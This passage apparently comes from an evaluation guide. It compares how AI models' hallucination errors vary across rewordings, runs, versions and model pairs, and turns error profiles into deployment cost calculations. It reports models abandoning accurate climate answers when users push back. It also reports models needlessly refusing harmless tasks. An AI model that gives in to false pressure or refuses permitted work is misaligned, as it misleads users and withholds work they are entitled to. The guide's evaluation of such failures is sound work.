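Here the limit is about 0.47. Tang and colleagues consider the +0.27 an artefact of their significance threshold, but the limit would still be only 0.69 if the true figure were zero. So models differ in which of these errors they make as well as in how many, at least as this software scored them. With so few tasks of each kind, measurement noise could account for part of the gap between these limits and 1.

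The overall ranking stayed fairly steady when the team repeated the tasks with 43 of the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always pick the most likely next word. The rank correlation between the two sets of hallucination scores was 0.88.

### The same model in different tests

Published results sometimes seem to contradict each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest conditional hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 but ranked at or near the bottom in Naser's citation audit.

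Most of this reversal comes from differences between the measures. Declining to answer lowers the conditional rate, and Haiku often declined. Naser's prompts called for at least eight references, and the failure rate counted only the references a model gave, so declining did not improve a model's score. Even on AA-Omniscience, the answers Haiku gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

Other reversals are harder to explain away. Six models appear in both the Hong Kong comparison and the results from Deniz and colleagues. Higher is better in every column:

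| Model | Factual score, HKU Business School | Older tests, Deniz and colleagues | New questions, Deniz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68–72 | 83.9 | 92.9 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 66.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 77.5 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Grok 3 | 36 | 74.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 72.1 | 90.7 |

The five models other than Grok 4 rank in the same order in the first two columns. Grok 4 is level with GPT-5 in the first column and last in the second. The Hong Kong test includes spotting false statements and contradictory premises, which may suit Grok 4, and the two teams may have run Grok 4 with different settings. On the new questions, Grok 4 is in the middle of a group that spans only 3.4 points.

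When two published results for a model conflict, a buyer should first convert both to the same denominator and check whether either prompt invited the model to decline. The buyer should then compare the other models that took both tests. If those models also rank in a different order, the tests probably measure different things. If only one model changes position, as here, the cause is more likely its settings or a particular strength or weakness of that model.

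### The same average with different mistakes

Suppose an evaluator asks a tool 100 questions and the tool gets questions 1 to 10 wrong. The evaluator then rewords all 100, and the tool gets questions 6 to 15 wrong. The error rate is 10% both times, but only five questions were wrong in both tests. Five others changed from wrong to right, and five changed from right to wrong.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity: average accuracy stays put while the answers to individual questions change. They tested 16 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts without changing what they asked. On Med-HALT, a medical test, they shuffled the order of the answer options. On TruthfulQA they shuffled the worked examples that came before the question. They then counted the questions on which at least two versions of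 the prompt produced different choices. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the prompts:

| | Accuracy | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |

On Med-HALT the two models are equally accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on almost twice as many questions. The gap between the two tests is harder to interpret, because shuffling the options may be more disruptive than shuffling the examples. The figures in the last column also depend on how many versions of the prompt someone tries, since an extra version can raise them but never lower them, so two tools are comparable only if they are tested on the same set of prompts.

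Ganesh and colleagues use this to divide answers into three groups: consistently right, consistently wrong and changeable. An answer counts as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same choice at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, which fits a test built around popular myths. Far more of the errors on Med-HALT were changeable, as they would be if the models were guessing.

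A profile that gives only an error rate doesn't show whether the errors are consistent or changeable, although the difference affects users. A consistent error misleads everyone who asks the question in the same way, and asking again doesn't expose it. With a changeable error, two colleagues may get different answers, which is confusing but at least warns them that something is wrong. Automatic detectors have the same problem with consistent errors. Four common methods that look for signs of uncertainty were better at telling consistent answers from changeable ones than right answers from wrong ones.

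Adding document search made the models more accurate but also introduced a new source of variation. Some questions that a model had consistently answered wrongly began to get varying answers. A small rewording was more likely to retrieve a different Wikipedia passage for questions whose answers varied than for those whose answers stayed the same. A deployer whose tool searches documents should therefore test rewordings on the whole tool, even if the model alone seems consistent.

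The models in this study are small and several years old. For each question, the study gave them fixed options and counted the option whose text a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The effect may be much larger or smaller in the written answers of a current tool.

### Repeated runs of current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, tested 18 current models on both repeated runs and small variations. The test has 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters, grouped into 136 families of four near-identical tasks. Each model attempted every task six times, without search or other tools.

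The main measures are based on four attempts at each task. If a model got *c* of the six attempts right, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that succeeds five times out of six scores 83% on ordinary accuracy, but only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. The published figures also show how often a model fails all four attempts. Subtraction then gives the share of tasks on which the results are mixed:

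| | Errors on a single attempt | Wrong in all four | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 24.5% |

Astra and Sol have almost the same error rate, but nearly all of Astra's errors recur on every attempt, so running a question again would expose some of Sol's mistakes and almost none of Astra's. This difference rests on only about a dozen of the 544 tasks, so a deployer should confirm it on its own questions before relying on it.

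Small error rates add up when a model has to succeed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right (four at each of four tasks) in 92.4% of families and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 63.0%, although their single-attempt accuracies were only 6.6 points apart. Refusals of harmless tasks account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

Failure on one task did little to predict failure on its near-copies. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between failures within a family of near-copies was between 0.09 and 0.20, and in most families with any failure, only one of the four tasks was failed. A list of questions that a tool once got wrong is therefore a poor guide to which similar questions it will get wrong, and its error rate over many questions is more informative.

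These are not ordinary hallucination rates, because about 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, and Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed in earlier trials. The errors closest to hallucination made up 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model missed the actual wording of the question and either answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

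### Over days and under pressure

Public chatbots can also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures or policies as current and gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Clear failures of consistency were rarer, though Full Fact found a handful, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

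A daily test of this kind measures the whole tool. If an answer changes overnight, the cause could be chance, a different search result or an unannounced update. Users face all three, so the test fairly measures what they see, but it can't show which one caused the change.

An answer can also change within a conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate after users pushed back. A test without follow-up questions would have recorded the first answers as correct. If staff are likely to argue with a tool, the evaluator should add a follow-up such as "Are you sure? I read the opposite" to some questions and report those results in a separate row.

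### From one version to the next

Two recent updates show how unevenly a new version can change a model. The table gives the share of task families in *Humanity's First Exam* in which the model got all 16 attempts right:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 70.8% | 83.3% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
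| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Images | 30.5% | 62.4% | 73.9% | 90.2% |
| All families | 49.7% | 73.7% | 83.4% | 92.4% |

Reasoning and language hardly changed in either update, though that row has only 18 families and wide margins. Images improved a great deal, and the gap between the two rows fell from 51 points in Fable 5.1 to 21 in Fable 5.2. Both older models were among the leaders in September 2026, and Kelly and colleagues could test their successors by November, so a profile of either would have been out of date within about two months.

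An update can also change how much a setting matters. When reasoning effort went from very high to low, GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points on the all-families measure, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18. Someone who kept the low setting to save money, having found it nearly as reliable in the old version, would have lost the new version's whole advantage and ended up with a less reliable model than before.

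Newer versions do not always make fewer errors. Naser's audit gave every model the same citation prompts, so it is possible to compare the number of failed references as well as the rate. The counts below use the stricter of Naser's two matching thresholds, with the more lenient one in brackets:

| | References given | Failure rate | Failed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% (16.7%) | about 3,540 (1,310) |
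| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% (9.3%) | about 405 (330) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% (19.2%) | about 3,780 (1,490) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% (22.8%) | about 3,880 (1,560) |

The newer GPT model produced far fewer bad references at either threshold. But it also gave fewer than half as many references, and most of those were probably copied from lists in the prompts. Its references from memory may therefore have improved much less than it appears from the table. The newer Haiku gave fewer references than the older one and still got slightly more of them wrong.

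Other comparisons between versions also show both improvements and declines. GPT-6 Astra had a much lower conditional hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions but worse on tasks with supplied documents.

On easier factual questions, error rates have changed little between versions. In the test by Deniz and colleagues, the share of wrong answers fell from 9.0% for GPT-4o to 7.1% for GPT-5, and from 9.1% for Claude 3.5 to 8.2% for Claude 4.5. It rose from 9.0% for Grok 3 to 9.3% for Grok 4 and 10.7% for Grok 4.1. Most strong models get such questions right, so there is less room for change than in tests designed to be hard.

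Some habits may depend more on the developer than on the model version. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second model grader found less hedging (26%, 10% and 6%) but the same order. This difference could affect a profile, because hedged errors are counted separately. The study did not label hedging in correct answers, so models may hedge just as often when they are right. It also covers only one point in time, so it is unknown whether the habit will last through the next few releases.

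### What to rely on, and how to check the rest

The steadiest part of a profile is the error rate averaged over many questions on one task, for one version with fixed settings. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, rewording changed these averages by only about a point, far less than the gaps between tasks. Rankings on short factual questions also stay much the same on new questions of the same kind, so a published ranking is a reasonable basis for a shortlist while the versions it covers are still on sale.

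Rates of declining, hedging and asking for clarification depend heavily on instructions and settings, so they hold only for the tool exactly as tested. Buyers can learn very little from a result on one question about how the tool will handle a similar one. They should repeat all of these measurements when the model version changes, even if the product keeps its name.

Whether two tools keep their different mixes of error types is still mostly an open question. Models often differ on citations, numbers and unclear requests by more than chance would explain, but nearly all of these differences were measured in a single round of testing. Deniz and colleagues came closest to a proper repeat by regenerating their questions three times, but they compared totals.

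A deployer can run the missing test on its own shortlist by drawing a second sample of questions and checking which results from the first test predict the new ones. In this invented example, tools A and B have almost the same total error rate in the first test. Someone who knew only the totals would expect both tools to perform at about their combined average, with reference failures in 5% of research answers and wrong numbers in 5.5% of summaries.

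| | First test | Second test | Profile misses by | Totals miss by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference failures | 9% | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| A, wrong numbers | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| B, reference failures | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 3 points |
| B, wrong numbers | 9% | 8% | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| Average | | | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |

The profile's predictions are twice as accurate as those based on total scores, so the difference between the tools is worth acting on. If the profile had done no better, the buyer could choose on the total score and skip the detailed profile next time. All four rates moved towards the middle in the second test. Extreme results usually do, because chance helped to make them extreme, so the evaluator should expect any striking gap to shrink.

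The second sample should consist of new questions rather than repeats. Running 300 questions three times produces 900 answers, but if the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.7, those answers give only as much information about the error rate as 375 separate questions. Repeats are useful for finding out how many errors are consistent. About 100 of the questions are enough for that, with each put to the tool in three wordings and each wording run twice.

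## How many errors different models share

Two tools can have the same error rate in every cell of a profile and still get different questions wrong. Each can then be used to check the other, because when they disagree, at least one answer is wrong. If both give the same wrong answers, the second tool is useless as a check, and its agreement makes a false answer look confirmed. A profile lists error rates but not how much the errors overlap, so an evaluator has to measure the overlap separately.

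### Measuring the overlap

Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false statements and a second model, used as a checker, wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false statements. If the checker fails only where the first model also fails, both accept 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this rate false agreement and calculate it as follows:

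false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here, *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If a merger took place in 2018 and one model says 2017 while the other says 2019, the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. When models' answers are compared to catch errors, the important figure is therefore how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, compared with chance.

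### When both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link.

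Agreement was higher between models with the same developer (by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm) and between models with the same base architecture (by 8 points on Hugging Face). It also rose with accuracy. On Helm, the regression implies agreement of about 74% for two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models. The most accurate tools on a shortlist are therefore more likely than weaker ones to give the same wrong answer when they miss the same question.

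The comparison with random picking exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter baseline that allows for each model's tendency to favour certain letters. The test compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, each with four options:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
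|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

The result for Opus could be due to chance, but the other two results are unlikely to be. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. On one of these, every model chose D but the answer key gives B, so the key may be wrong.

The layout of a test can also make errors coincide. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 small models 500 multiple-choice questions and moved the options to new letters. Apart from overall skill, the strongest shared pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct option, not the content of the question. Much of this pattern came from one tiny model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Little of it remained when Ali counted a question as correct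 only if the model got it right with the correct option in each of the four positions. Evaluators using multiple-choice questions should therefore rotate the options before concluding that two models lack the same knowledge.

Asking the same model again is often no better than asking a similar one. In Ding's audit, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten attempts. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) gives this weakness as a reason to compare answers from different models.

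### A different family or a better checker

Buyers often look for a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether this helps by having 15 open models from five families judge the same fixed statements. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

The formula explains why the gain is so small. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of false statements, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate reduces it to 2.9%. A buyer should therefore consider the checker's accuracy on the task before its model family.

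These measurements come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across model families than within them. The models' own yes-or-no answers did worse, with false agreement of 13.3% when they accepted as many statements as the classifiers did. None of the models could reason before answering, so current tools may do better.

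Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find shared errors without an answer key. An evaluator asks both models whether 61 is larger than 72, then separately whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

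### What more models can add

The benefit of adding models to a panel shrinks quickly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

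The panel was 72.0% accurate on one set of sentences, about the same as its best member (71.8%), but on another set it was 77.7% accurate and its best member 84.2%. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, however, the panel beat every individual judge, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

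Correlations between pairs cannot show how often a whole group fails. In the invented example below, three models each get two of four questions wrong, and every pair shares exactly one error:

| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | All three wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | question 1 |
| Second group | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | none |

The second group could in principle answer everything correctly, if something told the user which model to trust each time. The first group could not. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to set a limit: no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than at least one model is right. The study measured the limit on a pool of 67 models, though some tests used fewer:

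| | Models | Questions | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

Guessing alone could produce the 100%, because if 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, there were ten (12.7%) that no model answered correctly.

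Real methods fell well short of the limit. On a mix of easier questions, Chen tried four programs that choose a model for each question, and the best achieved 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. Majority votes among three models were on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on the easier mix, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, combining answers from different models was about 2.7 points more accurate on the hard test than using repeated answers from the best one.

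If every model is wrong, choosing among their answers cannot produce the right one. But if the answers differ, a person can still see that there is a problem and look the answer up.

### Errors that belong to one model

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found much less overlap when they separated two causes of error. They asked three small models each factual question six times. They counted the answer as known if a model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then asked the known questions again in a different setting, such as after an instruction to be factual or after wrong answers to other questions. One model had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be entirely factual and precise.

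The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong in the new settings. For each pair of models, Simhi and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of questions in both models' sets by the number in either set. The overlap was about 0.6 to 0.8 for known questions, but 0.1 to 0.36 for errors on questions that both models knew. The models therefore knew mostly the same facts but got mostly different ones wrong.

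However, errors can be related even when the overlap is low. Two models that each err independently on 5% of questions would have an overlap of only about 0.03, and if each erred on 20%, it would be about 0.11. Most of the reported overlaps are probably above chance, even though most of the errors are not shared. *HalluScore* found that pairs of models from the same family shared 62–70% of their hallucinated questions, while GPT-5 often shared less than 35% with other models. The GPT-5 result calls for the same caution, because GPT-5 made fewer errors and so had fewer to share.

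Naser's audit of references from ten models provides the strongest evidence that agreement between models can be a useful filter. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% matched a real work. The share rose to 87.4% for titles that two models cited and 95.6% for those that three or more cited.

The contrast probably looks sharper than it is, partly because of the prompts that listed real papers and partly because a slightly garbled title of a real paper counts as a separate title, probably one that only a single model produced. Agreement between closely related models is also weaker evidence, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an overlap of 0.54 in the titles they cited, while most pairs had 0.15 to 0.25. Even so, a rise from 16.5% to 87.4% is far too large to dismiss.

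### Why some errors coincide and others do not

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different kinds of answers. An invented paper title may have a dozen words, and nothing leads two models to choose the same dozen. Two models are much more likely to repeat the same misconception if it is common in the text both were trained on. A badly written question can also mislead both models, and a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models can choose the same one by chance.

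Removing the options from multiple-choice questions makes every model more likely to be wrong, since none can guess the right letter, but it also lets their wrong answers differ in more ways. Chen measured only the increase in errors, and the multiple-choice studies can't measure how much wrong answers vary without options. The agreement rates in those studies are therefore weak evidence of how often two chatbots would write the same false sentence.

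Software packages fall between these extremes, because their names are short and follow conventions. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 2,282 invented package names from five models, and 104 of them came from all five. Those 104 are under 5% of the names, but adding up the published counts gives them 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Counting distinct names therefore understates how often a programmer would run into errors that the models share. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name and that models extend naming rules too far.

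*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found a similar split in Rust code. Of the invented module names, 55% appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other invented items.

### Which errors a second model can catch

The table applies these findings to a second model that answers the same question without seeing the first model's answer. The last three rows are inferences, because the studies of shared error mostly cover short answers and fixed statements.

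| Error | Would a second model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Invented paper or book | Usually, though a database lookup is more reliable. |
| Slip on a fact the model otherwise knows | Usually, if the second model knows the fact. |
| Common misconception | Often not, because both may have learned it. |
| Invented package name | Often not for the names that models mention most. |
| Wrong number from a document | Probably if the cause is careless copying, but probably not if a misleading label or layout would confuse any model. |
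| Unflagged assumption | Rarely, because most models answer without asking and tend to choose the most prominent reading. |
| Overstated interpretation | Unknown. Both models may drop the same caveat. |

A second model that is shown the first model's answer and asked whether it is correct can still miss errors that both models make. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated graders that judged answers against their own, and these graders passed any wrong answer they shared. The graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. A checker that opens the cited source has a better chance of catching a misconception because it isn't relying only on its own memory.

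An evaluator who has graded two tools on the same questions can measure how many errors they share with no extra work except comparing the wrong answers. Suppose that out of 300 short-answer questions, tool A gets 30 wrong, tool B gets 24 wrong, and both are wrong on 12, giving the same wrong answer on nine of those. If their errors were independent, both tools would be expected to be wrong on only two or three questions.

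| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 258 |
| Only A wrong | 18 |
| Only B wrong | 12 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 |

The tools disagree on 33 questions, and a person who checked all of these would find 21 of A's 30 errors. The tools agree on the other 267, and nine of those answers are wrong (3.4%, with a 95% range of about 1.8% to 6.3%). This is well below A's error rate of 10%, but about three and a half times the rate expected if the tools' errors were independent, even if they gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong. The evaluator should repeat the count for each main error type, because tools that rarely invent the same reference may still misread the same table.

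## Turning a profile into a deployment decision

An evaluator who has measured two tools still has to decide which one to use, for what work and with what checks. Error rates alone do not settle this. Checks catch some kinds of error far more often than others, and an uncaught error can cost anything from a minute's irritation to a lost lawsuit. A simple rule combines these things into an expected cost per output:

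expected cost = sum over error types of (error rate × miss rate × cost of an uncaught error) + cost of checking + (needless refusal rate × cost of a needless refusal)

The error rates come from the profile. The miss rate is the share of errors of one type that the organisation's checks fail to catch. A needless refusal is a request that the tool declines, or answers with a question, when it could have answered properly. The loss from a needless refusal is mostly the time someone spends doing the work instead. If the tools differ in price, the sum should also include their running costs.

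Adding up error rate × miss rate, without the costs, gives the residual error rate, which is the share of outputs that still contain an error after the checks.

### Two tools that both err in 8% of reports

Suppose tools A and B each make one error in 8% of their reports and none in the rest. Looking up every reference catches 95% of invented citations, and human review catches 40% of wrong numbers.

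| | A makes | B makes | Checks miss | A leaves | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 2% | 6% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Wrong number | 6% | 2% | 60% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Total | 8% | 8% | | 3.7% | 1.5% |

B leaves fewer than half as many errors as A, because most of its errors are the kind that software catches. But it leaves three times as many invented citations. In 1,000 reports, B leaves two more invented citations than A and 24 fewer wrong numbers. A is the better tool if an uncaught invented citation does more than 12 times as much harm as an uncaught wrong number.

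The 40% catch rate also needs to be measured. The evaluator can plant 50 wrong numbers in reports, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before the reports are sent out. If the reviewers find 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 28% to 54%. Across that range, A would leave errors in 2.9% to 4.4% of reports and B in 1.2% to 1.7%, so B would still leave errors in fewer reports.

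Suppose an uncaught invented citation costs €1,000 on average and an uncaught wrong number €500. The lookup costs €0.20 per report and the review €5, or about six minutes of someone's time. A needlessly refuses 3% of requests and B 5%, and each needless refusal costs €10.

| Expected cost per report | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | €50.30 | €70.50 |
| Lookup only | €31.50 | €13.70 |
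| Lookup and review | €24.50 | €14.70 |

Tool A is cheaper without checks, but tool B is cheaper with a lookup. The review is worth paying for with A, where it prevents €12 of losses per report, but not with B, where it prevents €4 and costs €5. An organisation should therefore choose the tool and the checks together. If each report saves half an hour of work worth €25, B with a lookup yields a net gain of €11.30 per report, while A with both checks barely breaks even.

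### The costs inside a leaderboard

Any score that combines right, wrong and missing answers has to give wrong answers a weight. The net score on AA-Omniscience treats the harm of a wrong answer as equal to the benefit of a right one, and few organisations would choose exactly that weighting.

Two current models show how much the price matters. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 available to all users on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers a day later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

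On version 1.1 of the test, Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting gets 79% of questions right and 12% wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon at high reasoning has an accuracy of 58% and a conditional hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 4.5% of all questions wrong.

At medium reasoning, Carbon's conditional rate is only 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) indicates that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The table assumes 49%, close to the 48% that the earlier Gemini 4 Argon scored with the same conditional rate. This gives wrong answers to about 2% of the questions. Each cell shows the total value of the answers to 100 questions, if a right answer is worth 1 and a missing answer is worth 0.

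| Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 (max) | Carbon (high) | Carbon (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 58 | 49 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| 2 | 55 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 31 | 40 | 41 |
| 10 | −41 | 13 | 29 |

The break-even penalty for a wrong answer between two models is the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in their wrong ones. Fable gives 30 more right answers than Carbon (medium), 79 versus 49, and 10 more wrong ones, 12 versus 2, so the break-even is 3. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The assumed accuracy has little effect on this result, since the break-even would be 3.5 at 45% and 2.9 at 50%. Carbon (high) does best in a narrow range of penalties, between about 2.8 and 3.6.

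Acting on Fable's answers to these questions is worse than not asking if a wrong answer does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Ordinary work is usually easier than this closed-book test, so a buyer should use the rates from its own profile in the same formula.

The benchmark's publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), weighs errors differently in its general Intelligence Index. The index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination, measured as one minus the conditional rate, a weight of 5%. Fable earns about 10.0 of the 15 available points and Carbon (high) about 10.3, which is practically a tie. Fable leads by 13 points on net score, which is calculated from the same answers to the same 3,000 questions.

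Running costs can change the choice again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model takes an average of 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for each task in the index, though most of these tasks are much longer than a factual question. Carbon (high) costs $7.76 per task at standard prices. Keverenge's (2026) *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* reports that the launch rates doubled to these prices on 1 December. If Fable avoided an uncaught error in one task out of 20, it would pay for itself only where such an error costs more than about $375.

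### What errors have cost

Courts provide the best public evidence on the cost of an invented citation. In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals in effect set fines of $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for an invented quotation or a misstatement of the law, as Law & Crime reports. In March 2026 the same court considered a brief whose errors came to at least $16,500 at those rates. It imposed a fine of $10,000, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Attorney Fined 10,000 Dollars for Filing AI Generated Brief*.

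Fines can be smaller than the costs and attorney fees a court imposes with them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge in Oregon imposed about $110,000 in fines and attorney fees for what he called a "notorious outlier", ABA Journal reports. Mealey's' *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) gives the breakdown and adds that the court dismissed the case. By Voss's count, the filings contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, which come to exactly $15,500 at the state court's rates. The costs and fees were six times as much and brought the total to about $4,800 per false item.

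Most known penalties are lower. Vaquill, a vendor that tracks such orders, lists 19 US matters with amounts from $2,000 to the $110,204 in *Couvrette*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports sanctions of $3,000 in a Delaware federal court in November 2026. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

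A client can also lose the case. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) covers the first time that court dealt with the problem. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and later ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

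The harm from an error also depends on how the firm responds. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a survey of sanctions in the state bar publication NWSidebar, describes a firm that filed a brief with two invented citations, admitted it promptly and took steps that satisfied the court. A procedure for correcting errors quickly can therefore lower the expected harm without changing the tool's error rate.

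There is less evidence from outside the courtroom. Voss reports that Deloitte Australia partly refunded the price of a government report, about AU$440,000, in October 2025 after readers found fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation in it. Voss also reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful false statements in its AI Overviews, because it considered them Google's own statements. Other courts may not follow, but a company that publishes a chatbot's answers to customers should allow for the possibility that they will.

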